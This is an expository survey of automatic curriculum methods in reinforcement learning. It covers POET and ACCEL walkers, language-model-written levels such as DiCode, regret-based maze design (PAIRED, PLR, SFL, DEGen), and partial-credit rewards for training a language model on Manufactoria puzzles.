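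Wang and colleagues (2020) also answered the objection that the original experiments used only one optimiser. They picked an early, a middle and a late course from each of five POET runs, choosing the one with the lowest starting score at each stage. They tried both ES and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on these 15 targets. They ran each optimiser directly on the target and also with a curriculum that raised the ground from flat to full height in steps of 2%. Each of the four combinations had five runs per target, 300 in all, with as many simulation steps as POET had spent on the target, its ancestors and the transfer attempts into them.

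The controls solved many early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones, and neither optimiser solved a late course. Since PPO also got stuck, the original failures were not due to ES alone. The selection problem remains, and is perhaps a little worse, because the targets were now the hardest-looking courses that POET had solved.

The paper introduces ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, to measure whether a run keeps producing new courses. A course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when measured against all the walkers the run has produced so far, and if a walker in the run later solves it. Across five runs of each algorithm, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's was still rising at 60,000, though more slowly after 30,000. A 60,000-iteration run takes about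 12 days on 750 processor cores.

The count can rise without any walker becoming more capable overall. Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from one run on its first 80 courses and found that they were specialists, with limited success even on courses older than their own. Specialists leave many courses that no existing walker can solve, so a course can count as new partly because the walkers' skills are narrow.

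### One walker for all courses

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) challenged POET most directly. Its method, ACCEL, also mutates courses, but it uses PPO to train a single walker on all of them instead of a population. It keeps the courses with the highest estimated regret (the best achievable return minus the walker's return) and does not measure novelty.

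They trained ten such walkers on courses built from the settings for stumps, gaps and roughness that POET had used. As training went on, a growing share of the stored courses met all three of POET's conditions for an extremely challenging course, so such courses can be generated without a population of walkers that swap courses. This is consistent with the failure of POET without transfer, because there every walker had to learn alone, whereas in ACCEL the walker can immediately use what it learns on one course on the next.

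Generating such courses is easier than mastering them. On new courses of the hardest class, ACCEL's walkers succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% and 2% for two other automatic curricula. Parker-Holder and colleagues also rebuilt six extremely challenging courses from the settings in POET's published charts. Success rates were low, although nine of the ten walkers finished at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts. The comparison puts ACCEL at a disadvantage, because POET's specialists had each practised on one fixed layout, while ACCEL's walkers faced a new layout on every attempt. Parker-Holder and colleagues accept that specialists may solve courses their generalist cannot, but at the risk of overfitting to one course.

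ACCEL also used far fewer simulation steps than POET, though its paper gives two figures for the share. The figure is less than 0.05% of POET's steps in the introduction, but less than 0.5% in the results section and in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023). The second figure is more plausible. A full POET run has 860,000 training steps, with 512 episodes per training step and at most 2,000 simulation steps per episode, for a total of at most about 880 billion simulation steps. ACCEL used 2.07 billion, which is at least 0.2% of POET's total.

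In the same experiments, a walker trained with PPO directly on the standard Hardcore task for a billion steps scored 239, about the same as ACCEL's walker. Direct training can therefore handle moderate stumps and gaps, and a curriculum seems to become necessary somewhere between that level of difficulty and POET's harder courses.

Other researchers have applied POET's loop to video games. Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020), in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, evolved levels and players together for two simple games modelled on *Zelda* and *Solar Fox*, starting from a single easy level. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022) notes that such systems eventually create levels that training from scratch cannot solve, and infers that transfer is necessary. That doesn't follow, because a curriculum without transfer might still solve them. POET's runs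 without transfer are better evidence for this claim, despite their smaller budget.

### Courses written by language models

POET's courses can vary only as much as the format that describes them allows. A language model can instead write a description or a program, drawing on general knowledge of what makes a task interesting or difficult.

*LLM-POET* (Aki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024) made the smallest change, keeping Enhanced POET's loop but using a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate the terrain, as a grid of characters, from descriptions such as "difficult environment with mountains". To mutate a course, Aki and colleagues gave the model either the same description or an altered one. The agents were soft robots made of blocks, scored by the distance they travelled. On each course, the robot from the evolving population was compared with the best of five robots trained there from scratch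 with PPO. It scored higher by an average of 1.11 ± 0.42 with the language model and 0.83 ± 0.42 with the older terrain generator.

Both gains are positive, which supports POET's central finding with a different body and optimiser. The 0.28 difference between the generators is much less certain. It is smaller than the uncertainty of either average, so the "34% increase" in the paper's abstract is only suggestive.

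Later systems generate whole programs. OMNI-EPIC (2025) uses language models to write code for varied tasks that seem both new and learnable, and *SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses an evolving coding agent to build environments for embodied agents. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) argue that OMNI-EPIC treats its tasks as separate challenges rather than as steps towards a harder one. Their own system, DiCode, has a fixed target, the game Craftax, in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights through underground floors.

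In DiCode, a level is a Python program that sets the layout, the starting equipment, some of the rules and a goal. The system picks as a parent an earlier level that the agent solves at least half the time, but whose existing variants the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. An open-weight model with 235 billion parameters receives a description of the parent and the agent's success rates, then describes a new level and writes its code. One early level gave the agent extra supplies and ready-made workstations for crafting iron armour. After the agent had learned to craft the armour, the model wrote a variant without the help. The agent trains on a mixture of new levels, old levels and the real game, which always gets 20% of the steps.

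Reaching a level's goal ends the episode and earns the agent a large bonus. The bonus is twice the agent's recent average return in the real game or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. Without this bonus, the agent collected the game's easy early rewards and ignored the goal. The bonus deliberately changes the best policy, but only on the practice levels.

After 2 billion steps, agents trained with DiCode reached an average return of 48.55 in new game worlds, over eight runs. The best comparison method, plain training with no curriculum, reached 41.59. DiCode's agents defeated two late-game enemies, the gnome warrior in 15% of episodes and the gnome archer in 11%, while every comparison method stayed at 0% for both.

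| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parent level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| 80-billion-parameter model | 45.88 |
| 30-billion-parameter model | 44.38 |
| Model chooses only the goal | 42.82 |
| No parent level or success rates for the model | 41.12 |

Choosing the parent at random lowers average return by only about two points, but success against the two gnomes drops to 0.6% and 0.1%. The choice of parent matters most for tasks at the end of a long chain of skills. Writing levels without information about the agent is no better than having no curriculum.

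DiCode avoids POET's selection problem, because Mitsides and colleagues fixed the game before training and tested every method on the same unseen worlds. But the comparison still favours DiCode, because the rival curricula could vary only the terrain, while DiCode could also provide equipment and change the combat rules. The "goal only" result suggests that this freedom accounts for most of the gain. A person who wrote practice levels with the same tools might have done as well. The budget also counts only steps in the game, not the language model's computation.

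DiCode can get stuck on levels from which the agent learns nothing, and more computation would not fix this. It favours parent levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, because the agent should still have something to learn from a level it sometimes solves. But if the outcome depends on luck, p can stay near one half indefinitely, and DiCode keeps returning to that level. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also measuring how fast p changes, which would be zero on such a level.

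## Unsupervised environment design: mazes chosen by regret

POET trains a separate walker for each obstacle course. This approach can't work for a warehouse robot that picks objects out of bins, because the robot will encounter piles of objects that nobody foresaw. It needs one policy that can handle many levels, including new ones.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this problem *unsupervised environment design* (UED). The designer supplies a reward and an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Each setting of the parameters is a level. A teacher algorithm chooses the levels a student trains on and can choose different ones as the student improves. The teacher gets no information about which levels are useful or which ones the student will face later.

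The main example is a maze on a 13-by-13 grid. The teacher places the student, the goal and up to 50 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴³ ways to place the 50 blocks alone. The student sees only a 5-by-5 patch of the maze at a time. It earns 1 − 0.9M/T if it reaches the goal at step M of the T allowed, and nothing otherwise.

### Three teachers

The simplest teacher draws levels at random, which is called *domain randomisation*. Another looks for levels that minimise the student's return, to prepare it for the worst. Dennis and colleagues proposed a teacher that maximises *regret*, the best achievable return on a level minus the student's return there. Three levels show how these teachers differ. To keep the numbers simple, reaching the goal earns 1 however long it takes.

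| Level | Best return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly learnt | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The random teacher spends two thirds of the training on levels where the student can't improve. The return-minimising teacher keeps picking the level with the walled-in goal, because nothing the student learns can raise its return there. The regret-maximising teacher picks the partly learnt level. As the student gets better at that level, its regret there falls until another level has higher regret, and the teacher switches to that one.

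Dennis and colleagues saw the same difference with a simulated one-legged hopper, whose joints the teacher could twist. They raised the teacher's strength from a tenth of the hopper's strength to equal strength over 300 training iterations. From then on, the return-minimising teacher held the hopper's reward at zero, while the regret-maximising teacher kept the task feasible.

### What low regret guarantees

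A *minimax-regret* policy is one whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels, on which a score of 75 or more counts as success. A steady policy scores 75 on every level. Five other policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. The steady policy averages 75 and the others average 80, so training on random levels favours a policy that fails on one level. But minimax regret selects the steady policy, because it is 25 short of the best score on every level, while each of the others is 100 short on the level it fails.

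They proved a general version of this. Suppose that every outcome is either a success or a failure, that returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure, and that some single policy succeeds on every solvable level. That policy's regret is then always smaller than the gap. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap, so every minimax-regret policy must succeed on all solvable levels.

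The theorem is a good reason to expect robust students from this kind of teacher, but it doesn't cover these mazes because their reward doesn't meet its condition on returns. A success on the last permitted step earns 0.1 and a very quick one earns nearly 1, so successes can differ by almost 0.9, while the worst success and a failure differ by only 0.1. A student that solves an easy maze slowly might earn 0.2 where 0.9 was possible, for a regret of 0.7. Failing on a long maze where the best return is 0.5 gives a regret of only 0.5. A minimax-regret policy might therefore give up on the long maze to solve the easy one quickly.

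### PAIRED and its second student

Computing regret requires the best achievable return, which nobody knows for a freshly built maze. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second student and uses its return instead. The teacher builds a maze, both students attempt it several times, and the estimated regret is

best return of the second student − average return of the first student

The teacher and the second student train to raise this number, and the first student trains to lower it. If the goal is walled in, both students score zero, so the teacher gains nothing by building such a maze.

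The teacher's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the first student fails and the second solves. With 250 steps allowed, the estimated regret is 0.96 if the second student reaches the goal in 10 steps and 0.64 if it takes 100. The mazes therefore start simple and become harder only as the first student learns to solve the simple ones.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how close the second student comes to the best possible return. If both students score 0.3 in every episode on a level where the best return is 1, the true regret is 0.7 but the estimate is zero.

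Dennis and colleagues proved that the first student ends up with a minimax-regret policy under two assumptions. Training must reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and the teacher and the second student must also be unable to gain by changing theirs together. Without the second assumption, both students could be useless. Suppose neither student ever moves and the teacher always walls in the goal. Neither student can gain by moving, since the goal is out of reach, and the teacher can't gain by opening the maze, since both students would still score zero. The second assumption rules out this equilibrium, because the teacher and the second student would gain if the teacher opened the maze and the second student walked to the goal.

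Either assumption may fail in practice, and Dennis and colleagues note that training several agents against one another may not converge. They also tried versions in which the teacher had no fixed partner, and whichever student was currently better took the second student's role. These versions did worse than the original.

They tested the trained students on human-designed mazes. All methods did well on the easiest ones. The table gives success rates on two hard ones, with ten attempts by each of five students.

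| Test maze | PAIRED | Return-minimising teacher | Random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The differences are large, but five students per method is a small sample. Dennis and colleagues also used another labyrinth and another maze to choose their training settings. The test levels were new to the students, but the methods had been tuned for levels of that kind.

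The teacher also has a sparse-reward problem, since it receives a single score only after placing dozens of objects. In another version, the teacher chose what to put in each grid cell in turn. The longest routes that students solved in that version averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the standard version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained teacher of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, on which both students score zero and the teacher learns nothing.

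### Replaying random levels

Levels can also be chosen without a trained teacher. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced PLR, which draws levels at random, scores each one, and replays those from which the student seems likely to learn most. The score is based on the errors δ in the student's value estimates, the same δ that actor-critic methods use to compute advantages.

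A score goes out of date as the student changes, so PLR also favours levels it has not replayed for a while. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives the probability of replaying a level as

(1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_stale

where P_score is higher for levels with high scores and P_stale for levels that have waited longest. If a buffer holds two levels with score probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and staleness probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, then with ρ = 0.3 PLR replays the first with probability 0.59 and the second with probability 0.41. On Procgen, a benchmark of games with generated levels, PLR combined with the previous leading method raised returns on unseen levels by over 76% compared with standard training.

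The original PLR trains the student on both new random levels and replayed ones. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, analysed this as a game with two teachers. One replays the levels with the highest regret and supplies a share q of the training, and the other supplies random levels for the rest. If returns always lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then at equilibrium the student's worst regret exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

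2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q)

For returns between 0 and 1, the limit is 0 when q = 1 and 0.2 when q = 0.9. When q = 0.5, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out because regret can't exceed 1.

Training on the random levels can do harm because it rewards habits that fail on other levels. Suppose most random mazes are so open that heading straight for the goal works well, while following the walls takes a few extra steps. If half the training consists of such mazes, the policy that does best overall may be one that gets lost in labyrinths.

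Jiang and colleagues therefore set q to 1. Their version, *robust PLR*, still plays random levels to score them, but updates the student only on replayed levels. In the mazes, it outperformed both the original PLR and training on random levels after the same number of updates, with ten runs per method. Both forms of PLR also outperformed PAIRED while using less than a tenth as many training steps.

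Jiang and colleagues then trained simulated racing drivers on random tracks and tested them on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. Robust PLR again beat the original, although it made half as many updates. They describe this as training on less data, which is true of the updates, but the simulator still has to run every attempt, including those not used for updates.

PAIRED did badly on the racing tracks. Its teacher found tracks that happened to suit the second student, the tracks became simpler over time, and the first student drove poorly even on those. Adding replay to PAIRED helped a lot, but it still did worse than training on random tracks.

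### Two estimates of regret

The guarantee for robust PLR assumes that the replaying teacher knows the true regret. In practice Jiang and colleagues used two estimates, neither of which needs a second student. *Positive value loss* (PVL) averages the advantages Aₜ over an attempt of T steps and counts negative ones as zero:

PVL = (1/T) × Σ max(Aₜ, 0)

*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) compares the highest return the student has ever achieved on the level, Rₘₐₓ, with its value estimates V(sₜ):

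MaxMC = (1/T) × Σ [Rₘₐₓ − V(sₜ)]

In an idealised case, the goal is worth 1, γ and λ are both 1, and the value estimate equals the student's true success rate p throughout the attempt. Every step of a successful attempt then has an advantage of 1 − p, and every step of a failed one has an advantage of −p, which PVL counts as zero. Since a share p of attempts succeed, PVL averages p(1 − p). MaxMC is 1 − p if the student has ever succeeded.

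| Level | Success rate p | Regret | MaxMC | PVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved sometimes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So even with perfect value estimates, PVL does not measure regret. Both formulas also give zero to a solvable level that the student has never solved, even though such a level has the highest regret. That may not matter much, because a student that never reaches the goal gets no reward to learn from.

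Wrong value estimates are more damaging. If the student has mastered a level but its value estimate there is still 0.4, both formulas give the level a score of 0.6. PVL would then rank it above every other level in the table.

### Editing levels instead of drawing them

Random drawing becomes less useful as the student improves, because very few random mazes are hard in an interesting way. ACCEL, the method from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* that also trained walkers on POET's courses, builds on levels that have already proved useful. It adds one step to robust PLR. After the student trains on a replayed level, ACCEL edits the level slightly, for example by adding or removing a few blocks. It then tests the student, without updating it, on the edited level and stores the level if its PVL is high enough.

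This relies on similar levels having similar regret. If they do, one good level leads to many more, and a maze can grow from an empty room into a labyrinth over many edits. Small edits can also change what the student has to do. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three descendants of one maze that look almost the same from the start, but the route to the goal differs in each, so a student can't succeed by memorising one.

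On random mazes of 51 by 51 cells, ACCEL's students solved 53% and robust PLR's solved 25%, averaged over five students per method, while the other methods failed. These mazes were far larger than any in training, and an attempt can last more than 5,000 steps. The successful students roughly followed the wall on their left. This rule works in mazes of any size if all the walls are connected, which explains how training on small mazes could prepare the students for large ones.

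### Levels where nothing more can be learnt

High regret does not always mean that the student can improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. The student earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for choosing the wrong one.

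The best return on each maze is 1. A student that goes left with probability x earns 2x − 1 on the first maze and 1 − 2x on the second, so its regrets are 2 − 2x and 2x. The larger of the two is lowest at x = ½, where both are 1. Training cannot reduce the worst regret below 1, because the student cannot tell the mazes apart.

The example can be extended with ordinary mazes in which reaching the goal earns 0.9. Regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, so a teacher that maximises regret ignores them and alternates between the two T-mazes forever. The student may never learn to solve an ordinary maze, yet its policy is minimax-regret because its worst regret is already as low as possible. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. The theorem by Dennis and colleagues does not rule it out, because no single policy succeeds on both T-mazes.

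Beukman and colleagues solve the problem in rounds. The first round finds a minimax-regret policy as usual, which here means tossing a coin in the T-mazes. The algorithm then sets aside the levels the teacher used and fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on them. The next round minimises the worst regret on the remaining levels without changing that behaviour. In the example, the teacher can now choose only ordinary mazes, and the student learns to solve them while still tossing a coin in the T-mazes. They proved that each round keeps the regret on earlier levels the same and never raises the worst regret on the rest.

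The restriction can hurt the student's performance if a solvable level starts out looking exactly like a T-maze, because the student must then choose at random there too. The algorithm, ReMiDi, would also have to run until the teacher had used every level, which Beukman and colleagues consider neither feasible nor necessary in practice. They present ReMiDi as a proof of concept. In their experiments with high irreducible regret, students with an ordinary regret-maximising teacher stopped improving early, while ReMiDi's students kept learning.

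### Choosing levels by success rate

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the usual regret estimates pick out useful levels in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot navigates with a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels for a student trained with PLR, with equal numbers from each tenth of the range of success rates. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels the student could already solve. PVL was weakly related to how much the student could still learn, but it varied so much that many mastered levels also scored highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect poor value estimates, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings to judge how well it is doing. The idealised calculation above suggests that the formula for PVL is not the cause.

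They replaced both estimates with the *learnability score*

p(1 − p)

where p is the measured success rate. It is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels that the student always or never solves. Rutherford and colleagues explain it as the chance of a success from which to learn, p, times the room for improvement, 1 − p. The score also has a direct link to policy gradients. If a policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of success, then p(1 − p) is exactly the slope of the expected return, so the level with the highest score is the one on which a small step improves the student most. Success-rate filters for language-model training use the same idea.

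Their method, *Sampling for Learnability* (SFL), tests the student on 5,000 random levels by default and stores the 1,000 with the highest scores. It then makes 50 updates, using half stored levels and half new random ones, before testing again. At 2,000 steps per level, each round of testing takes 10 million simulation steps. This is practical on simulators that run thousands of copies in parallel, but would take very long on a slow one.

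Rutherford and colleagues also objected to the usual tests on a few hand-made mazes, because the choice of mazes is arbitrary. They ran each trained student on 10,000 random solvable levels, found the small percentage on which it did worst, and measured its success on those again. The second measurement matters because the student may have done badly on some of those levels the first time only through bad luck.

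On the full set of levels, all methods did about equally well with a single robot. On each method's worst levels, SFL did clearly better than random levels, PLR and ACCEL. It also did better with four robots. In the standard grid mazes, it did about as well as the others on hand-made tests and better on the worst cases.

Rutherford and colleagues also tested regret separately from its estimates. They gave a teacher only solvable levels and had it choose among them by 1 − p, which is close to the true regret. This was the only method that matched SFL with a single robot. It predictably failed when they included unsolvable levels, because 1 − p is highest on those levels. Regret itself therefore seems to be a good guide in this environment, and PLR and ACCEL seem to have done worse because they estimate it poorly.

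The learnability score does not solve the T-maze problem, because a student that guesses at random keeps succeeding half the time. The same is true of the levels decided by luck that can trap DiCode. SFL would still show the student some ordinary mazes, but only because half of its training levels are random. Rutherford and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

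### Keys, doors and larger mazes

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which SFL also does badly. It adds a key and a locked door to the grid mazes. In most random mazes the student can ignore the key and walk around the door. The door blocks the only route to the goal in only a few random mazes, but it does so in every test maze.

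Mead and colleagues argue that PVL looks for the wrong sort of surprise. It is high when the student does better than expected, whereas a hard level usually makes the student do worse than expected. Their estimate, *maximised negative advantage* (MNA), measures how far an attempt falls below its own most promising point. For a step t and the n steps after it, let

Vⱼ = the discounted rewards from the first j of those steps + γʲV(sₜ₊ⱼ)

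which is the student's estimate, j steps later, of what the attempt is worth from step t onward. The basic quantity is

Gₜ = max(V₀, V₁, …, Vₙ) − Vₙ

Suppose there are no rewards on the way, γ = 1, and the student's value estimates over three successive states are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. With n = 2, the best estimate is 0.8 and the last is 0.2, so G is 0.6, which reflects that the student reached a promising position and then lost it. MNA averages G over different values of n, with less weight on longer stretches, and over all steps of the attempt.

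If the environment is deterministic and the value estimates are correct, the student could repeat the moves that led to the state worth 0.8 and continue from there. The best return from the start is therefore at least 0.8, and the regret is at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. This bound no longer holds with learned value estimates, and an overestimate can give an impossible level a high score. MNA therefore gives a score of zero to any level that the student has never solved.

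Their other proposal, DEGen, returns to a trained teacher. The teacher adds each part of the maze when the student first sees it, instead of building the whole maze in advance. Its reward for each part comes from the student's next few steps, until the teacher adds another part. This makes the teacher's reward much less sparse, and the teacher no longer places blocks in corners that the student never visits.

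Earlier attempts to improve trained teachers had mixed success. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) added bonuses for varied behaviour to PAIRED, among other changes, and reported performance comparable with replay methods. Mead and colleagues write that trained teachers still tend to perform worse than replay methods. In their tests, a teacher that built complete mazes in advance did much worse than every other method.

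Mead and colleagues ran each method eight times. In ordinary mazes, DEGen started more slowly but ended up doing about as well as the best replay methods, and MNA improved both PLR and ACCEL. In the 13-by-13 mazes with keys, DEGen did best and PLR with MNA came next, while PLR with either of the older estimates did extremely poorly. SFL also did poorly, which they suggest is because its score uses only the outcome of an attempt. When they enlarged the training mazes to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, every method they compared got worse, but DEGen's lead grew.

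These comparisons give each method the same number of student updates. Training with DEGen takes about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL because the teacher must also learn, so its lead might be smaller if all methods had equal training time. Mead and colleagues accept that replay may be the better choice for small mazes. Using DEGen also requires working out which level parameters affect what the student is about to see, which is easy on a grid but much harder for a camera in a three-dimensional world.

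MNA does not solve the T-maze problem. A student that expects 0 but earns −1 at the wrong end produces a large negative surprise half the time, however long it trains.

### New levels and new policies

The maze experiments give good evidence that the choice of training levels affects how well a student copes with new ones, but much less evidence about policies that ordinary training can't reach. Students trained on random levels never solved the Labyrinth, so they failed to learn a general skill. However, the POET researchers trained directly on their courses, while Dennis and colleagues did not train any student directly on the Labyrinth. A student trained that way might have learned a route through it and been lost everywhere else.

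The walking task comes closer to testing the other claim, because standing still is a known local optimum there. Parker-Holder and colleagues let the teachers vary all eight course settings and tested the walkers on five kinds of course. ACCEL's walkers reached almost 75% of the maximum score, nearly three times as much as PLR's. Many random courses are far too hard for a beginner, and Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that the other walkers learned to avoid falling instead of moving forward. Editing levels helped in both mazes and walking, but starting from easy levels mattered more for the walkers, as one would expect if early failures taught them to stand still.

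In a smaller version with five settings, ACCEL's walkers finished the standard Hardcore course in 65% of attempts, compared with 21% for PLR's. But direct training on Hardcore had worked about as well, so ACCEL only avoided a problem caused by a poor choice of levels. This is a weaker achievement than finding a gait that direct training could not find.

Choosing levels doesn't change the reward on any level, but it can change which policy is best for the mixture when the student can't tell levels apart. Suppose the goal is on the left in 90% of T-mazes, and the student earns 1 for turning the right way and −1 for turning the wrong way. The policy with the highest average return always goes left. It earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, but has a regret of 2 in the mazes with the goal on the right. The minimax-regret policy tosses a coin, which earns 0 on average and has an expected regret of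 1 in every maze. A designer who knows that the student will face the same 90% split in use should train on levels in that proportion. Minimizing regret makes more sense when the proportions are unknown, or when a rare failure would be very harmful.

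## Tasks a language model never solves at first: Manufactoria and graph search

A teacher that chooses levels by success rate never chooses a task the student always fails, because such a task has a learnability score of zero. In 2025 two groups tested ways to get a language model to start learning such tasks. Sun, Cao and colleagues, in *RL Grokking Recipe*, succeeded by temporarily giving partial credit. Prakash and Buvanesh found that several rewards for partial progress failed but easier examples worked.

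### Programs for a toy factory

*Manufactoria* is a 2010 browser game in which a factory sorts robots by the strips of coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned it into a small programming language with two kinds of node. A *puller* removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a different node depending on that colour, while a *painter* adds a colour at the back. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the end node and rejects one that leaves the factory elsewhere or loops forever. A model can hardly have memorised the answers, because the language and puzzles are new and the old game's solutions existed only as images.

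The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. In each puzzle, the program must accept a tape if it contains a given sequence of colours, such as BRRR (one blue followed by three reds). Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles at pass@128.

In one failed attempt, the model wrote a program that looks for B, R, R and R in turn and rejects the robot at the first colour that doesn't fit. It therefore rejects RBRRR, which contains the pattern but doesn't start with it. After training, the model wrote a program that goes back to an earlier node instead of rejecting the robot. For example, if it meets a second B where the pattern needs an R, it treats that B as the possible start of the pattern.

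Even if all 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles fail, the average success rate could still be as high as about 0.02%, or one in 4,000, at the 95% confidence level.

### A warm-up on partial credit

Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, using 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts per puzzle. They ran each program on a set of test tapes and compared three ways of rewarding it.

| Reward | Result |
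|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | no progress |
| Share of tests passed | levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Share of tests passed, then pass-or-fail | about 450 flat steps, then a rapid rise to nearly 100% |

Training with the pass-or-fail reward stalled because GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group average, so when every rollout fails, all the advantages are zero. Partial credit gives failed programs different rewards. If four programs pass 50%, 50%, 50% and 70% of the tests, the last one gets a positive advantage and the others a negative one. The reward has to be the pass rate itself, because a potential-based shaping term built from the pass rates would add the same amount to every rollout's return, and subtracting the group average would cancel it.

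Training with partial credit alone probably levelled off because a model can get much of that credit without working out how to solve the task. If half the test tapes lack the pattern, a program that rejects every tape passes half the tests. A program that accepts only tapes starting with the pattern passes slightly more.

The model may have written some programs that passed every test even during the 450 flat steps. Each step has 768 rollouts, so at a success rate of one in 10,000, the model would succeed about once every 13 steps, or about 35 times in 450 steps. Sun and colleagues call the rise that followed *grokking*, a term for sudden improvement after a long period with little visible progress.

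The curve's steep rise could come from rare successes that build on one another rather than from a sudden discovery. Suppose the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of success, and the success rate p is small. The number of successes per step is proportional to p, and each success raises p by an amount also proportional to p, so p grows at a rate proportional to p². Under this rule, going from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about as long as going from 0.02% almost all the way to 100%. An ordinary chart would show a long flat line and then a steep rise. This is a simplified model of training, but it means that we can't determine when the model found the key idea from the shape of the curve alone.

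The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model on HAS. It also appeared when Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on another Manufactoria family and on programs that simulate bouncing balls, although the untrained model occasionally succeeded there. On that Manufactoria family, performance collapsed when training continued long after the rise.

### Why the strict reward has to come back

Partial credit changes the objective. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a policy that passes 90% of the tests every time scores higher on average than one that passes all of them half the time and none otherwise, even though only the second policy ever solves the task.

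| Policy | Average partial credit | Average pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of tests every time | 0.9 | 0 |
| All tests half the time, otherwise none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All tests every time | 1 | 1 |

Partial credit gives the first policy a higher reward than the second, whereas the strict reward ranks the first lower because it never produces a working program. A policy that always passes every test is best under both rewards, so partial credit changes which policy is best only if the network can't represent a perfect one. But ranking imperfect policies in the wrong order can still prevent training from reaching the perfect one.

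Suppose the model can reliably write a program that passes 90% of the tests, and it tries a more ambitious design that passes all of them with probability q and none otherwise. Under partial credit, the ambitious design earns a higher average reward only if q is above 0.9. Under the strict reward, which is given only for passing every test, it does so whenever q is above zero. This may be why switching from partial credit to the strict reward worked when partial credit alone did not.

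Clay and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in their film-quotation task. They replaced the exact-match reward with one based on edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or change to get the quotation. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's exact-match rate to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the exact-match reward. But for the copy that had already practised the quotation, the exact-match reward produced more exact matches. Clay and colleagues think edit distance gives too little incentive to turn a close approximation into the exact text.

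Switching to the strict reward restores the original objective, but training stalls again if the warm-up ends before the model has any chance of a complete success. Timing matters in the same way when a designer fades out an exploration bonus.

### Practice on related puzzles

Sun and colleagues also tried a curriculum instead of partial credit. The model first practised basic puzzles, such as accepting tapes that start with given colours. It then practised one of two intermediate families before moving on to HAS.

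In the REGEX family, a program checks whether the tape matches a repeating pattern, such as BRB one or more times followed by RR any number of times. In the COMPR family, the program reads blue as 1 and red as 0 and checks whether the resulting binary number is at least a given value, such as 27. The two families were about equally hard for four widely used language models. Yet the model trained on REGEX later solved almost all HAS puzzles, while the one trained on COMPR plateaued at a low success rate.

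Sun and colleagues explain this by saying that REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns, whereas COMPR involves comparing numbers. This is plausible but rests on one pair of families. If it is right, success rates aren't enough for choosing a curriculum, since a score such as p(1 − p) would rate two equally difficult families the same even if they required different skills.

The warm-up does not work on every family of puzzles. In the PREPEND family, the program must put given colours at the front of the tape, but a painter can only add them at the back. To add BR to the front of the tape RB, the program can paint a yellow marker and then BR at the back, which gives RB-Y-BR. It then moves colours from the front to the back until it reaches the marker, which gives Y-BR-RB, and removes the marker. With partial credit, the model's reward on PREPEND rose slightly and levelled off, but the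 model never solved a puzzle completely, so a strict reward would have had nothing to reinforce.

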